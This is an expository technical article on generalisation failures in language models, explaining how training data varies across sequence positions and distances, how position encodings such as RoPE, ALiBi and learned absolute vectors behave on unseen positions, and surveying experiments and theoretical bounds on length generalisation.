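# Generalisation failures in language models as shifts in training data across sequence positions

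## How training data can differ from one position in a sequence to the next

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text. Tokens are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. In training, the model predicts each token of human-written text from the tokens before it. Its error on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token, and training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average error. A token's position is its index counted from the start of the sequence. A sequence of 1,000 tokens therefore supplies 1,000 training examples, one at each position.

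Those examples differ from one position to the next. At position 3 the model has two earlier tokens to use, while at position 900 it has 899, and in many datasets few texts reach 900 tokens. Several lines of research use this unevenness to explain why a model can do well early in a sequence and badly later on. On this account, the later positions got less training data, data of another kind, or none. This is an interpretation that these lines of research share rather than a single named theory. Most competing explanations attribute the failures to how the architecture handles long inputs, whatever the training data.

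### How a transformer keeps track of position

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built around an operation called attention. For each token, the network computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. The score between token *i* and an earlier token *j* is the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. A softmax function converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output for token *i* is the weighted average of the values. The longest sequence a model can process is its context window. This can exceed the training length, the longest sequence used in training.

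The score does not depend on where *i* and *j* are in the sequence. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, shows that shuffling the input to plain attention shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Designers therefore add a position encoding. GPT-2 and BERT, two early transformers, use learned absolute vectors. A table holds one vector per row and one row per position, up to some maximum, and the network adds each vector to that of the token at the same position. The network learns row 700 only from training sequences that have a token at position 700.

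Rotary encoding (RoPE), which *When Attention Goes Blind* (2026) calls the default today, rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. The two rotations partly cancel in the dot product, so position affects the score only through the distance between the token being processed and the earlier token it attends to. ALiBi, which BLOOM and MPT use according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), leaves the vectors unchanged and subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each score. A model with no position encoding is called NoPE. It still gets some information about order, because a token at position 5 can attend to five tokens and a token at position 500 can attend to 500. Recent models combine these methods. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that alternates five RoPE layers, each with a 512-token window, with one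 NoPE layer that attends to the full context.

RoPE can compute an angle for position 1,000,000 as easily as for position 10, but Li warns that this does not guarantee the model can use position 1,000,000. RoPE rotates each pair of coordinates at its own speed. The fast pairs complete many turns within the training length, while the slowest do not complete one, so a longer input produces angles that did not occur in training. Li reports a calculation that 36 of the 128 coordinates in each Llama 2 attention head do not complete a turn within the training length of 4,096 tokens.

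### Which documents train which positions

When all training sequences have the same length, the training loss is a plain average of separate losses, one per position, and Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write it that way. With sequences of unequal length the positions carry unequal weights. Let *n*(*t*) be the number of sequences with at least *t* tokens, *L*(*t*) the average error at position *t* over those sequences, and *N* the total number of tokens. Then

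*L* = (1/*N*) Σ *n*(*t*) · *L*(*t*),

with the sum running over every position up to the end of the longest sequence. A sequence of 400 tokens has no term for position 401. Only sequences at least *t* tokens long train position *t*, and *n*(*t*) can stay level or fall as *t* grows but never rise.

Suppose a model is trained on ten documents, fed in one at a time, of which eight are 100 tokens long and two are 1,000. All ten train position 50, but only the two long ones train position 500, so position 500 gets a fifth as much data as position 50. If both long documents are novels, that data is also all fiction. More data of the same make-up would fix the shortage but not the lack of variety, because with a thousand times as many documents, two thousand would reach position 500 and all of them would still be novels.

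The model may still work at position 500. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so whatever it learns at position 50 is also in use at position 500. If that learning carried over perfectly, the counts would not matter. Researchers run experiments to measure how much of it carries over, and under which positional encodings and tasks.

Large-scale training seldom treats each document as a separate sequence. *FlashCP* (2026) describes document lengths as highly skewed. Early systems padded short documents with blank tokens, which wastes computation. The usual practice now is packing, which joins documents end to end and cuts the result into training sequences of equal length. Packing the ten documents above, which total 2,800 tokens, produces four sequences of 700 tokens, so every position from 1 to 700 gets four training examples.

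That evens out the number of tokens at each position but changes little else. A token that depends on something 500 tokens back in its own document still occurs only in the novels, so the position frequency (how often a given relative distance occurs in the training data) remains low for long distances. The tokens in between may also come from other documents. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) points out that under standard attention, a token can attend to an unrelated document in the same sequence.

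Developers can block this with a mask, but not all do. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026) reports that the Llama 3 team found such masks had "limited impact" in standard pretraining but were important when training continued on very long sequences, and that DeepSeek-V3 was trained on packed documents without any mask. If a developer uses the mask and also restarts the position count at every document boundary, the model trains on the ten documents as if they had not been packed, and only the novels supply training data at position 500 again.

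The openings of documents can also be scarce in training data. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the report on DeepMind's model Gopher, notes that cutting excerpts from documents at uniformly random points would almost never show the model a document's first token. The team therefore let the random starting point fall up to a quarter of an excerpt's length before the document began, and moved every such start to the first byte. For a document four times as long as the excerpt, one excerpt in sixteen then starts at the first byte.

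### Covariate shift along the sequence

Machine learning has standard terms for mismatches between training and use. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, defines covariate shift as a change in the distribution of inputs, from *p*(*x*) to *q*(*x*), while *p*(*y* | *x*), the distribution of correct outputs *y* for a given input *x*, stays the same. In concept shift, the correct outputs change while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Ordinary evaluation misses both because it splits one dataset at random into training and test parts. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, note that models with excellent scores on random splits have failed on other kinds of input, including longer sequences.

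A task such as "repeat the token three places back" gives a pure covariate shift, because the rule is the same at position 10 and position 10,000. Natural text also fits the definition if *x* means the whole preceding text. But if a model in effect uses only the last few words, the shift is closer to concept shift, since the words that usually follow "she turned to the" differ between a novel and a legal judgment.

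The textbook remedy for covariate shift is to weight each training example by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*). In the ten-document case, this means counting each example at position 500 five times, which balances the loss but does not add any novels to the training data. Where *p*(*x*) is zero, the ratio is undefined and weighting cannot help. Inputs that are improbable or impossible under the training distribution are called out-of-distribution. On such inputs, the predictions of some deep networks drift towards a constant.

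A shift can occur at positions or distances that training never covered. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of at most 16 tokens to output the token three places back. At length 48, its accuracy was still 1.00 with RoPE but fell to 0.37 with learned absolute position vectors, though it stayed high at the positions the model had trained on. Length generalisation means keeping performance on sequences longer than any in training. Distance generalisation is the separate ability to keep performance when related tokens lie at untrained distances in a sequence of unchanged length.

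Some positions can also appear only rarely in training. *Impact of Position Bias on Language Models in Token Classification* (2023) reports that, in four datasets for labelling words, between 74% and 86% of the sequences had 25 words or fewer. Content can change with position even where data are plentiful. The developers of the open model Olmo 3 assembled 639 billion tokens for long-context training, and according to *The Announcement Carries the Cue*, almost all of them come from scientific PDFs. A model trained on such data has seen much text at late positions, but nearly all of it is in one genre.

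Some shifts arise only inside the network. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence has an odd or even number of ones. Their evidence suggests that the transformers learned to count the ones with attention and then look up whether the total was odd. Longer sequences produce totals that the lookup stage never received in training. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training, so that the model was trained on every position it would later need, improved accuracy on longer sequences but did not make it perfect. Longer sequences also spread a fixed total of attention over more tokens, so the weight on any one relevant token tends to fall, an effect called attention dilution.

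The last difference arises when the model continues text it wrote itself. During training, it predicts every token from human-written text, but when it generates an answer, it predicts each new token partly from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Its own writing makes up a growing share of the context as the answer gets longer.

### Four quantities that rise together

A finding that "the model fails at late positions" can refer to any of four different failures, because four quantities grow together when a model reads a document from its first token: the position index, the depth into the document, the length of the input, and the largest relative distance between tokens. At position 900, for example, the model is 900 tokens into the document, has an input 900 tokens long, and can meet relative distances of up to 899.

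| Quantity | What it counts | A way to vary it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The token's index in the sequence | Number the same tokens from 500 instead of from 1 |
| Depth in the document | Tokens since the document began | Fill the same positions with a passage from a document's opening or from its middle |
| Input length | Tokens the model can attend to | Delete filler and leave the other tokens' position numbers as they were |
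| Relative distance | The gap between two related tokens | Move filler from in front of the pair to between them, so that the later token stays put |

Simpler tests tend to change two quantities at once. Suppose an input of *N* tokens has a fact at position *e* and a question about it at the end. The distance from question to fact is *N* − *e*, so moving the fact must also change the distance or *N*. Rearranging filler cannot avoid this, which is why the table uses edited position numbers. In a model that uses only RoPE, numbering the tokens from 500 changes no attention score, because every difference between positions stays the same. A failure at late positions in such a model must therefore come from distance, input length or content, not from the index itself.

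Published tests control these quantities to different degrees. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) examined models that match images to captions, trained mostly on single-sentence captions. Putting copies of "This is a photo." in front of a caption made image-to-text retrieval worse in every model, but the copies both moved the informative words to later positions and made the input longer. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) studied position bias, which means using the same information better or worse depending on where it appears in the input. It sorted Wikipedia articles into five length bands, so that articles of similar length could be compared, and used queries that targeted the beginning, middle or end of an article. A test set in *Distance between Relevant Information Pieces Causes Bias in Long-Context LLMs* (2024) put about ten relevant pieces into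 each input and varied their location and spacing separately, at four set lengths from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens.

*Indexing* (2026) trained models at a single length, and they reached perfect accuracy at that length. On inputs half as long, which contain only positions seen in training, accuracy fell towards chance as the training length grew. A change of length can therefore reduce accuracy even when no position is new. The result may not carry over to RoPE, because the position encoding in these models uses the training length as its scale.

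### Reading a per-position loss curve

The most direct way to look for problems along a sequence is to plot the average loss at each position. In a model that works well, this loss falls from left to right because later tokens have more context behind them. An ideal predictor could always ignore extra context, so extra context cannot increase its average loss. Cagnetta and colleagues make the same argument in terms of entropy: the lowest loss any model can reach at a position is the uncertainty that remains about the next token given the preceding ones, and this floor falls as the context grows. From the early part of such curves, they estimated that the reducible part of the floor shrinks as a power of context length, with exponent 0.325 on a set of simple stories and 0.265 on Wikipedia text, so ten times as much context cuts it roughly in half.

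The fall in loss at later positions depends on the data as much as on the model. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found it for language and for video frames but not for images, where the loss is highest at the first pixels and near the centre of the picture. The length of the training sequences also matters. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that modestly sized models trained on sequences of eight tokens could beat the largest models trained on 1,024 tokens at the earliest positions. The first eight positions make up less than 1% of the loss in a 1,024-token sequence.

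The slope of the loss curve across positions shows how the model uses context. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) explains this with positions 90 and 100. If text is equally hard to predict everywhere, then predicting token 100 from the 90 tokens just before it is as hard as predicting token 90 from everything before it. A lower loss at 100 must then come from the ten most distant tokens. If the curve is flat there, those tokens contributed nothing, either because they held nothing useful or because the model could not use it. This argument depends on equal difficulty at all positions, which the paper's dataset comes close to by rotating each sequence by a random amount.

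Perplexity over a whole input, which papers often report, is a poor substitute for the loss at each position. It is the exponential of the average loss so far, and that average can keep falling after the loss itself has levelled off. If the loss averages 3.0 over the first 1,000 tokens and stays at 2.5 from there on, the running average falls from 2.75 at token 2,000 to 2.55 at token 10,000, so the model appears to improve steadily while its loss is constant.

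A curve can also change shape because the averages at different positions cover different documents. In the ten-document example, the average at position 100 covers all ten documents and the average at position 101 covers only two novels, so a jump there may only mean that novels are harder to predict. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) avoid this by cutting 10,000 long documents to the same length and feeding them to the model one at a time. The average at every position then covers the same documents, but the result holds only for long documents.

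They also use a one-number summary from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), the difference in loss between roughly the 50th and the 500th token. A larger difference does not always mean better predictions. One of their models, which runs a block of its layers twice, had a larger drop in loss from early to late tokens than an ordinary model of the same depth, but this was because its loss started higher, and it predicted worse even at the end of the sequence.

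A healthy curve falls, so a flat one can hide damage. A cleaner check is to have the model predict the same token from shorter and longer stretches of the preceding text. *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing* (2022) did this for GPT-J and two versions of GPT-2 with up to 1,023 tokens of context. Most of the improvement came within the first 16 to 64 tokens, but proper nouns kept getting easier to predict well beyond 162. If a model predicts token 5,000 better from the last 1,000 tokens than from all 4,999, the extra context is making the prediction worse. This comparison can't isolate the cause, because cutting the context shortens the input, removes the long distances between tokens and usually restarts the position count.

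## Copying a token at positions never seen in training

In ordinary text, content changes along with position, so a failure late in a document has several possible causes. A synthetic task can remove the effect of content. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, a small transformer reads a string of random tokens and has to output the token *K* places before the last one. The tokens are drawn independently from a vocabulary of 20, so the model can't use their content to work out which one to copy, and a guess is right 5% of the time.

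The researchers trained a network with one layer and one attention head on strings of 8 to 16 tokens and tested it on strings of up to 48. With *K* = 1 and results averaged over eight runs, RoPE and learned absolute vectors both gave perfect accuracy at the trained lengths. On longer strings, accuracy with RoPE fell slowly, to 0.83 at 48 tokens, while accuracy with the learned vectors dropped immediately to about 0.07, barely above the 0.05 expected from guessing.

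In *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, Han, Chai and Wang (2026) ran a similar test with 12 token types and training lengths of up to 20. At length 60, their one-layer models output the previous token correctly 87% of the time with RoPE and 8% with learned absolute vectors, no better than guessing.

RoPE's accuracy declines mostly when the model must copy the previous token (*K* = 1). With *K* = 2, its accuracy at 48 tokens was still 1.00, and Han and colleagues also measured 1.00 for the token five places back. When *K* = 1, the head's positional preference peaks on the last token, right next to the target, and the head relies on token content to move attention off it. Average attention still peaked on the correct token in every run, at every length and for every *K* tested, but the weight on that token shrank through attention dilution.

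### Why a rotary score does not depend on length

Take one pair of coordinates, which RoPE turns by an angle ω per position. Before the rotation, let the query of token *i* have length *a* and angle α in this pair, and let the key of token *j* have length *b* and angle β. RoPE moves the two angles to α + *i*ω and β + *j*ω. The dot product of two vectors in a plane is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair contributes

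*ab* cos(α − β + (*i* − *j*)ω).

The positions appear only as *i* − *j*. The full score is the sum over all pairs divided by a constant, so it also depends only on relative position. The score between the last token and the token two places back is therefore the same in a 48-token string as in a 16-token string with the same tokens in those two places.

A 48-token string also contains distances from 16 to 47, which never occurred in training, and one of those could score higher than the correct distance. This did not happen in the trained heads with *K* = 2 or more because, averaged over tokens, the query is close to the key turned back by *K* positions. This makes α roughly β − *K*ω in each pair, so the pair's contribution becomes *ab* cos((*D* − *K*)ω), where *D* is the distance *i* − *j*. Every pair peaks at *D* = *K*, and because the pairs turn at different speeds, they do not all peak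 together at any other distance in the tested range. The cosine similarity between the average query and the turned-back key was 0.83 for *K* = 2 and 0.87 for *K* = 3, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The algebra does not guarantee this alignment. The researchers also trained a version without the softmax, which used the raw scores as attention weights. Its scores still depended only on distance, but with *K* = 2 its accuracy fell from 0.96 at 16 tokens to 0.07 at 48. It had fitted the distances in its training data, and nothing constrained its scores at other distances.

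### Why an absolute vector outside the range stays untrained

The other version of the model adds a vector *p*ₜ to the token at position *t*. No training string has more than 16 tokens, so *p*₁₇ appears nowhere in the calculation of the training loss, and the derivative of the loss with respect to *p*₁₇ is exactly zero at every step. Gradient descent with learning rate η and weight decay λ (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) therefore changes it only by

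*p*₁₇ ← *p*₁₇ − η(0 + λ*p*₁₇) = (1 − ηλ)*p*₁₇.

The vector keeps its random starting value if λ is zero and shrinks towards zero if λ is positive. Either way, it contains no information about the task, and the same is true for every later position. Measurements with *K* = 2 are consistent with this. Without weight decay, the untrained vectors ended up about as long as the trained ones (8.08 against 8.18), and with mild decay they nearly vanished (0.20 against 3.83). Accuracy on long strings was between 0.08 and 0.10 in both cases, so the size of the untrained vectors does not matter.

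In training, the head learned pairings between position vectors, such as attending from position 16 to 14 and from 15 to 13. It has no pairing for position 48, but it still has to attend to something. Some trained vectors attract more attention than others, and that ranking stays the same when the string gets longer. The attention peak therefore stays at a fixed position inside the training range, while the target moves away with the end of the string. With *K* = 2 and no weight decay, the peak was near position 8 on average but varied from run to run. With the strongest decay, it was near position 14, which is where the answer is in the longest training strings.

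The researchers' two-layer model had to answer at every position, not only at the end. With learned absolute vectors, its accuracy was 0.66 at length 24, 0.51 at length 32 and 0.37 at length 48. The 16 trained positions make up 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33 of strings of these lengths, so average accuracy falls as more of the string lies at positions where the model can only guess.

The researchers tried three repairs on the one-layer model after training. They stretched the table of 16 vectors over the longer string by interpolation, reused the last trained vector for every later position, and shrank the position numbers to fit the trained range. Accuracy stayed at 0.05 or 0.06 each time. Reusing one vector makes the later tokens indistinguishable by position. Shrinking 48 positions into 16 leaves the token two places back only two-thirds of a position away, but the learned pairings are for tokens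 two positions apart.

Absolute vectors are not worse in general. Han and colleagues also trained models to output the first token of the string. With learned absolute vectors, and the last trained vector reused for later positions, accuracy was 1.00 at length 60, because the first token is always at position 1, which has a trained vector. With RoPE, accuracy was 0.13 at length 30, because the first token's distance from the end grows with the string and reached values not seen in training.

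A model can fail at an unseen position even when that position's vector needs no training. The original transformer computes absolute position vectors from sines and cosines, so position 60 has a vector whether or not training reached it. Models of this kind still scored only 0.22 at length 60 when copying the token three places back. Han and colleagues prove that some weights solve such a task at every length, but training on short strings did not produce them. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) similarly proves that an idealised learner, which chooses among solutions with a norm-based penalty, can generalise to longer inputs on many problems with learned absolute positions, but this guarantee does not extend to ordinary training.

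### Sums that fail when they move

The same failure occurs in arithmetic, a less extreme case than strings of random tokens. In *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, Yudin (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with learned absolute position vectors to read a sum such as 45 + 80 one character at a time and give the remainder after division by 97. The model trained on half of all possible number pairs and got 96.8% of a sample of the other half right. Accuracy was 99.0% when the sum was at the start of the input, but 0.7%, about chance, when eight characters of filler came before it.

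That drop alone is weak evidence about position, because the model had never seen filler either. Yudin's training recipe helps separate the two effects. It put filler in front of the sums so that they began at character 10 to 30, then widened the range to 50 and finally to 70. Each sum appeared in four versions, and training penalised the model when its outputs for them differed. Accuracy rose to between 97% and 98% at every tested starting point from 16 to 64. A fuller recipe, with varied wording and markers around the sum, gave similar accuracy at these positions but reached 80.5% on unfamiliar wordings, compared with 60.3% for the simpler recipe and 1.2% for the original model. Both recipes included the penalty, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from varied positions alone.

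Neither training recipe ever started a sum before character 10, and both models failed on sums that started earlier. With eight characters of filler before the sum, the fully trained model got 22.3%. The filler can't explain this failure, because the model was familiar with it by then. The early position vectors had also been trained, since filler occupied those positions throughout training, but they had never been trained on the digits that the task needs.

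Yudin also replaced the learned vectors with an ALiBi-style distance penalty. That model scored between 31% and 40% wherever the sum was placed, with no sharp drop, but it scored only 21.4% on the ordinary test. Because it had not learned the task, the result does not show whether relative encoding would have fixed the problem.

*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar failure in pretrained models. The team gave models a sentence with no text before it but numbered its tokens from, say, 101 instead of 1. GPT-2, OPT and BART became much worse at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but RoBERTa did not. For more than 70% of the sentences, GPT-2's perplexity was lowest with the normal numbering. In the OPT family, tested from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, performance dropped more in the larger models.

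All those position numbers lay inside the trained window, so their vectors had been trained and the zero-gradient proof does not cover them. A likely reason for the failure is that in packed training data a token at position 101 has 100 tokens before it, whereas in the test it had almost none. The weakness still matters in practice, since *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found that shifting the position numbers with padding affects text classifiers with learned absolute positions, but not the rotary models it measured, Qwen3 and ModernBERT.

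### Training with random position numbers

If missing positions cause the failure, training on those positions should reduce it, even if the training strings stay short. In *SHAPE*, Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues (2021) tested a simple version of this on translation models with sine-and-cosine position vectors. For each training sequence, they drew one random number from 0 to 500 and added it to every position, which kept the gaps between tokens the same. After training on sentences of at most 50 word pieces, the model with shifted positions scored 29.80 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 29.22 for normal numbering and 29.86 for a relative encoding.

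In a clearer test of the effect, they trained models on blocks of ten sentences, then moved the first sentence of a block to the end and scored its translation. With normal numbering the score fell from 28.81 to 20.74, and with shifted numbering from 28.51 to 27.06. The sentences came from the training data, so only their order had changed. The shifted model's advantage was greatest on rare words, which occur at only a few positions in any dataset.

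Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, randomised the gaps as well. At each training step they drew distinct numbers between 1 and 2,048, sorted them, and used them as positions. A string of five tokens might carry the numbers 12, 340, 341, 1,007 and 1,950. They trained models on strings of up to 40 tokens and tested them at lengths 41 to 500, on 15 algorithmic tasks. Accuracy rose by 12.0% on average. On string reversal with a relative encoding, it rose from 58.3% to 95.1%, where guessing gives 50%.

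Learned absolute vectors gained less consistently. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 99.5% on sorting but only from 50.8% to 53.0% on duplicating a string, and just five of the 15 tasks improved by more than ten points. All 2,048 vectors can now receive training, but the model also has to learn their order from scratch, which may be why so many tasks stayed hard. Accuracy on parity remained close to chance under every encoding. These figures are for the best of 30 runs per task, so a typical run would do worse. Ruoss and colleagues say they fix one of several causes of failure, and name the flattening of attention on long inputs as another.

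The experiment supports the untrained-position explanation because it changes only the position numbers of the training strings, not their length. If that improves accuracy at length 500, unfamiliar numbers must have been part of the problem. But with random gaps, the token three places back is no longer three numbers back, so the model has to rely on order instead of exact differences. Some of the gain could come from learning this different rule, regardless of which positions the training covers.

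Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo's *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) uses random fractions between 0 and 1, sorted and multiplied by 1,000, as position numbers in training. At test time the model spaces its positions evenly over the same range, so an input of any length fits, whereas Ruoss and colleagues have to choose a maximum beforehand. With RoPE, average accuracy on copying text at untrained lengths was 83.7%. Accuracy fell to 0.0% when the team drew the training numbers from a bell curve, which rarely produces values near the ends of the range, and left the test positions evenly spaced. It returned to 81.9% when they spaced the test positions to match the bell curve. Training positions were random in all three cases, so randomness alone can't explain the high accuracy. The test positions must also be ones that training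 covered well, at roughly the spacing it used.

In language modelling the benefit was small. Shimizu and colleagues trained models of about 100 million parameters and tested them on seven sets of common-sense questions, using the median length of each set as the training length. On questions longer than the median, average accuracy rose from 34.47% to 35.78%, with gains on four sets and slight losses on three. Accuracy on the copying-type tasks still declined as inputs grew.

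### From one layer to large models

Most current large models use RoPE and have no table of absolute vectors, so the zero-gradient proof does not apply to them. Their inputs can still contain distances between tokens that did not occur in training, and random numbering widens the range of distances seen in training too. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) combined random numbering with YaRN, which rescales RoPE's rotations for longer inputs. They fine-tuned pretrained models on texts of up to 8,000 tokens and widened the range of random positions with each pass over the data. On questions that require three facts from a text of 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B reached 83.9%, against 67.2% after the same fine-tuning with YaRN and normal numbering. For the larger Qwen3-14B, the figures were 87.5% and 81.6%.

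Random numbering also helped at positions the model had seen before fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B supports 32,000 tokens without any extension, yet random numbering improved its score at 16,000 (93.8% against 89.5%). The fine-tuning texts were shorter than that, so random numbering may have helped partly by keeping the model from tying a new skill to short distances. *Hybrid Latent Attention for Looped Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation. Shifted position numbers raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's average score at 16,000 tokens from 54.3 to 62.7, and the error they removed came from distances missing in its short training sequences.

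Small set-ups can also give misleading results about which encodings work. A single ALiBi head copied the previous token with an accuracy of about 0.97 in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* but only 0.18 in the tests by Han and colleagues. Their ALiBi models reached 1.00 with two layers and four heads. Learned absolute vectors stayed at 0.08 with the extra layer, so their failure is a more reliable finding than ALiBi's low score.

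A string of random tokens also prevents a model from finding a token by its identity and context, which large models can often do. Han and colleagues trained a two-layer ALiBi model on a task where content identifies the target, and it reached 0.84 on longer inputs, although their theory predicts complete failure from position alone. The copying experiment can't show how often a pretrained model depends on position as its task requires. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) found that large Pythia models are largely insensitive to where a string falls relative to the boundaries of their training sequences.

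## Copying across distances never seen in training

A test string longer than any in training contains new position numbers, and it can also put related tokens further apart than they were in training. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) separates these two changes by fixing the length. The model reads 256 tokens in both training and testing, most of them random numbers it does not have to predict. A control token marks the ten numbers just before it, and when the same control token appears again, the model has to output those ten numbers in their original order. The delay between the two control tokens was 15 to 25 positions in training and up to 120 in testing.

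A delay of 60 is new only in that the model never had to fetch a number from that far back in training. Training used the whole window, so it covered every position number. It also covered every RoPE rotation angle, because attention compares tokens at every distance in the window, related or not. The rule is the same at every delay, so this is a pure covariate shift, and any failure must come from the unfamiliar dependency.

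The main model had eight layers. With RoPE, ALiBi or no position encoding (NoPE), it was highly accurate at the trained delays. At other delays, NoPE generally did best, ALiBi came second and RoPE did worst. RoPE did well in the one-layer copying experiment, where the distance to the right token never changed. In this task the distance varies, so a head tuned to the trained distances would look in the wrong place at other delays. This is a guess, because the study did not analyse attention patterns. Nevermann and Gros suggest that the model has to find the earlier control token and count from there, and that it may be poor at judging the distance to that token.

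They report the best of five runs for each encoding, though the runs differed little. NoPE's lead also depends on model size. Small NoPE models struggled to learn the task even at the trained delays, where RoPE and ALiBi were much more stable.

Training on a wider range of delays helped, but with diminishing returns. The researchers trained models on delays from 0 up to 5, 10, 20, 30 or 50. Wider ranges raised the total accuracy at untrained delays but lowered its ratio to the total accuracy at trained ones. For example, using invented numbers, a model trained on delays up to 10 might handle another 10, while a model trained on delays up to 50 might handle fewer than another 50. The wider ranges also contained longer delays, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the gain came from the variety of delays or their length.

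Training on a second task that covers the missing distances has had mixed results. Nevermann and Gros trained models on ordinary copying at delays of 15 to 25 and on selective copying, in which the model outputs only the even numbers, at delays of 25 to 35. With RoPE, adding the other task mostly made accuracy on each task fall faster outside its own range. With ALiBi and NoPE, it mostly helped at moderately unfamiliar delays and hurt at larger ones. When they moved selective copying to delays of 45 to 55, ordinary copying with ALiBi and NoPE improved around those delays but got worse at its own trained delays. With RoPE, there was little transfer, and ordinary copying did not get worse at its trained delays.

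Accuracy fell only at certain delays, whereas the smaller number of examples per task in joint training should have lowered it at all of them. Training on one task at a given distance therefore does not reliably prepare a model for another task at that distance. Yudin's sums failed in a similar way at early positions, which had held filler but never digits during training.

### How long the training sequences must be

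These experiments do not show how much training would be enough. Huang and colleagues prove that for some tasks a finite training length suffices. Their idealised learner sees the right output for every input of up to *n*/2 tokens. It then picks a transformer that reproduces all of these outputs, favouring low complexity and little attention between distant positions. They show that for every *n* above some length *N*₀, the chosen transformer is also right on all inputs of up to *n* tokens.

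In the proof, the penalty leaves the learner only finitely many algorithms to choose from. Each wrong one makes a mistake on some input of finite length, so once training includes those inputs, only correct algorithms remain. The proof requires a task that a transformer can solve using no positional rules other than patterns that repeat with a fixed period and relations between tokens within a fixed distance of each other.

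Copying a string meets this condition if no token repeats, because the model can find its place by looking for the token it has just written, but copying arbitrary strings does not. The team also trained ordinary transformers on sequences of up to 50 tokens and tested them on sequences of 101 to 150. They found solutions for 13 of 17 simple formal languages in C-RASP, a small programming language built around counting tokens, and the models generalised on these. They proved that the other four languages have no such solution, and the models failed to generalise on them. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls the C-RASP framework the most predictive account of length generalisation its authors know of.

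The elimination proof does not give a value for *N*₀. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, derive one for one-layer models. They assume that both the learned function and the correct one are idealised transformers with the same limits on position, and that the two differ by at most ε on every string of up to *N* tokens. They then differ by at most a constant times ε on strings of any length, provided *N* is at least of the order of

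max{ 2^(*p*/γ), *L*²Δ⁷*S*⁶τ²/ε² }.

Here *S* is the number of token types, Δ the period of the position vectors, τ the greatest distance at which relative position matters, and *L* a measure of the size of the weights. The model rounds anything smaller than 2^(−*p*) to zero, and γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores.

The first term comes from the attention weights. In these models, a token whose score is γ below the highest gets *N*^(−γ) times the weight of the highest-scoring token, and this rounds to zero once *N* reaches 2^(*p*/γ). With *p* = 16, that takes 65,536 tokens if γ is 1 and about 4.3 billion if γ is 0.5. From then on, the model averages over the tokens with the highest score, so its output depends on the proportions of each kind of token among them. A much shorter string can reproduce those proportions closely. If the two functions agree on the short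 string, they must nearly agree on the long one. The second term is the length the short string needs for the proportions to match closely enough. Doubling the number of token types multiplies that term by 64.

These are upper limits, and a model may generalise much earlier. Izzo and colleagues trained small transformers on counting and averaging tasks and found that the error levelled off as test sequences got longer. The final level was lower after training on longer sequences and higher for more complex tasks, as the theory predicts. They also proved a bound for two-layer models, assuming exact arithmetic and no position vectors, but this bound grows exponentially with the size of the first layer's weights.

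*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer et al., 2026) proves that no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from model size for transformers with two or more layers and no rounding inside attention. Such a transformer can check whether a string encodes a whole-number solution to a given polynomial equation. If the training length were computable, a program could decide whether the equation has a solution by trying every string up to that length, but no algorithm can do this for all equations. The two-layer bound does not contradict this result because it covers only functions that change smoothly, and the equation-checking construction seems to need abrupt jumps.

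If the model also rounds inside attention, a bound exists but is exponential in the model's size. Yang and colleagues give the example of a one-layer transformer with *p* bits of precision that accepts exactly those strings containing at least 2^*p* copies of the letter *a*. For *p* = 16, the right answer for every string shorter than 65,536 tokens is "no", so any set of shorter training strings fits both this rule and "always answer no".

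All these bounds assume that the learner sees every string up to some length. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) instead assumes a random sample of strings, for transformers with rounding and no position encoding. If the strings are shorter than a threshold length *C*, the paper can give no guarantee, however large the sample. Just above *C*, few random strings contain the events that distinguish a right rule from a wrong one, so the learner needs a very large sample. With two token types and *C* = 10, the paper's formula gives a 10-token string a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing such events and a 20-token string a 59% chance, so doubling the length cuts the required number of strings about 600-fold.

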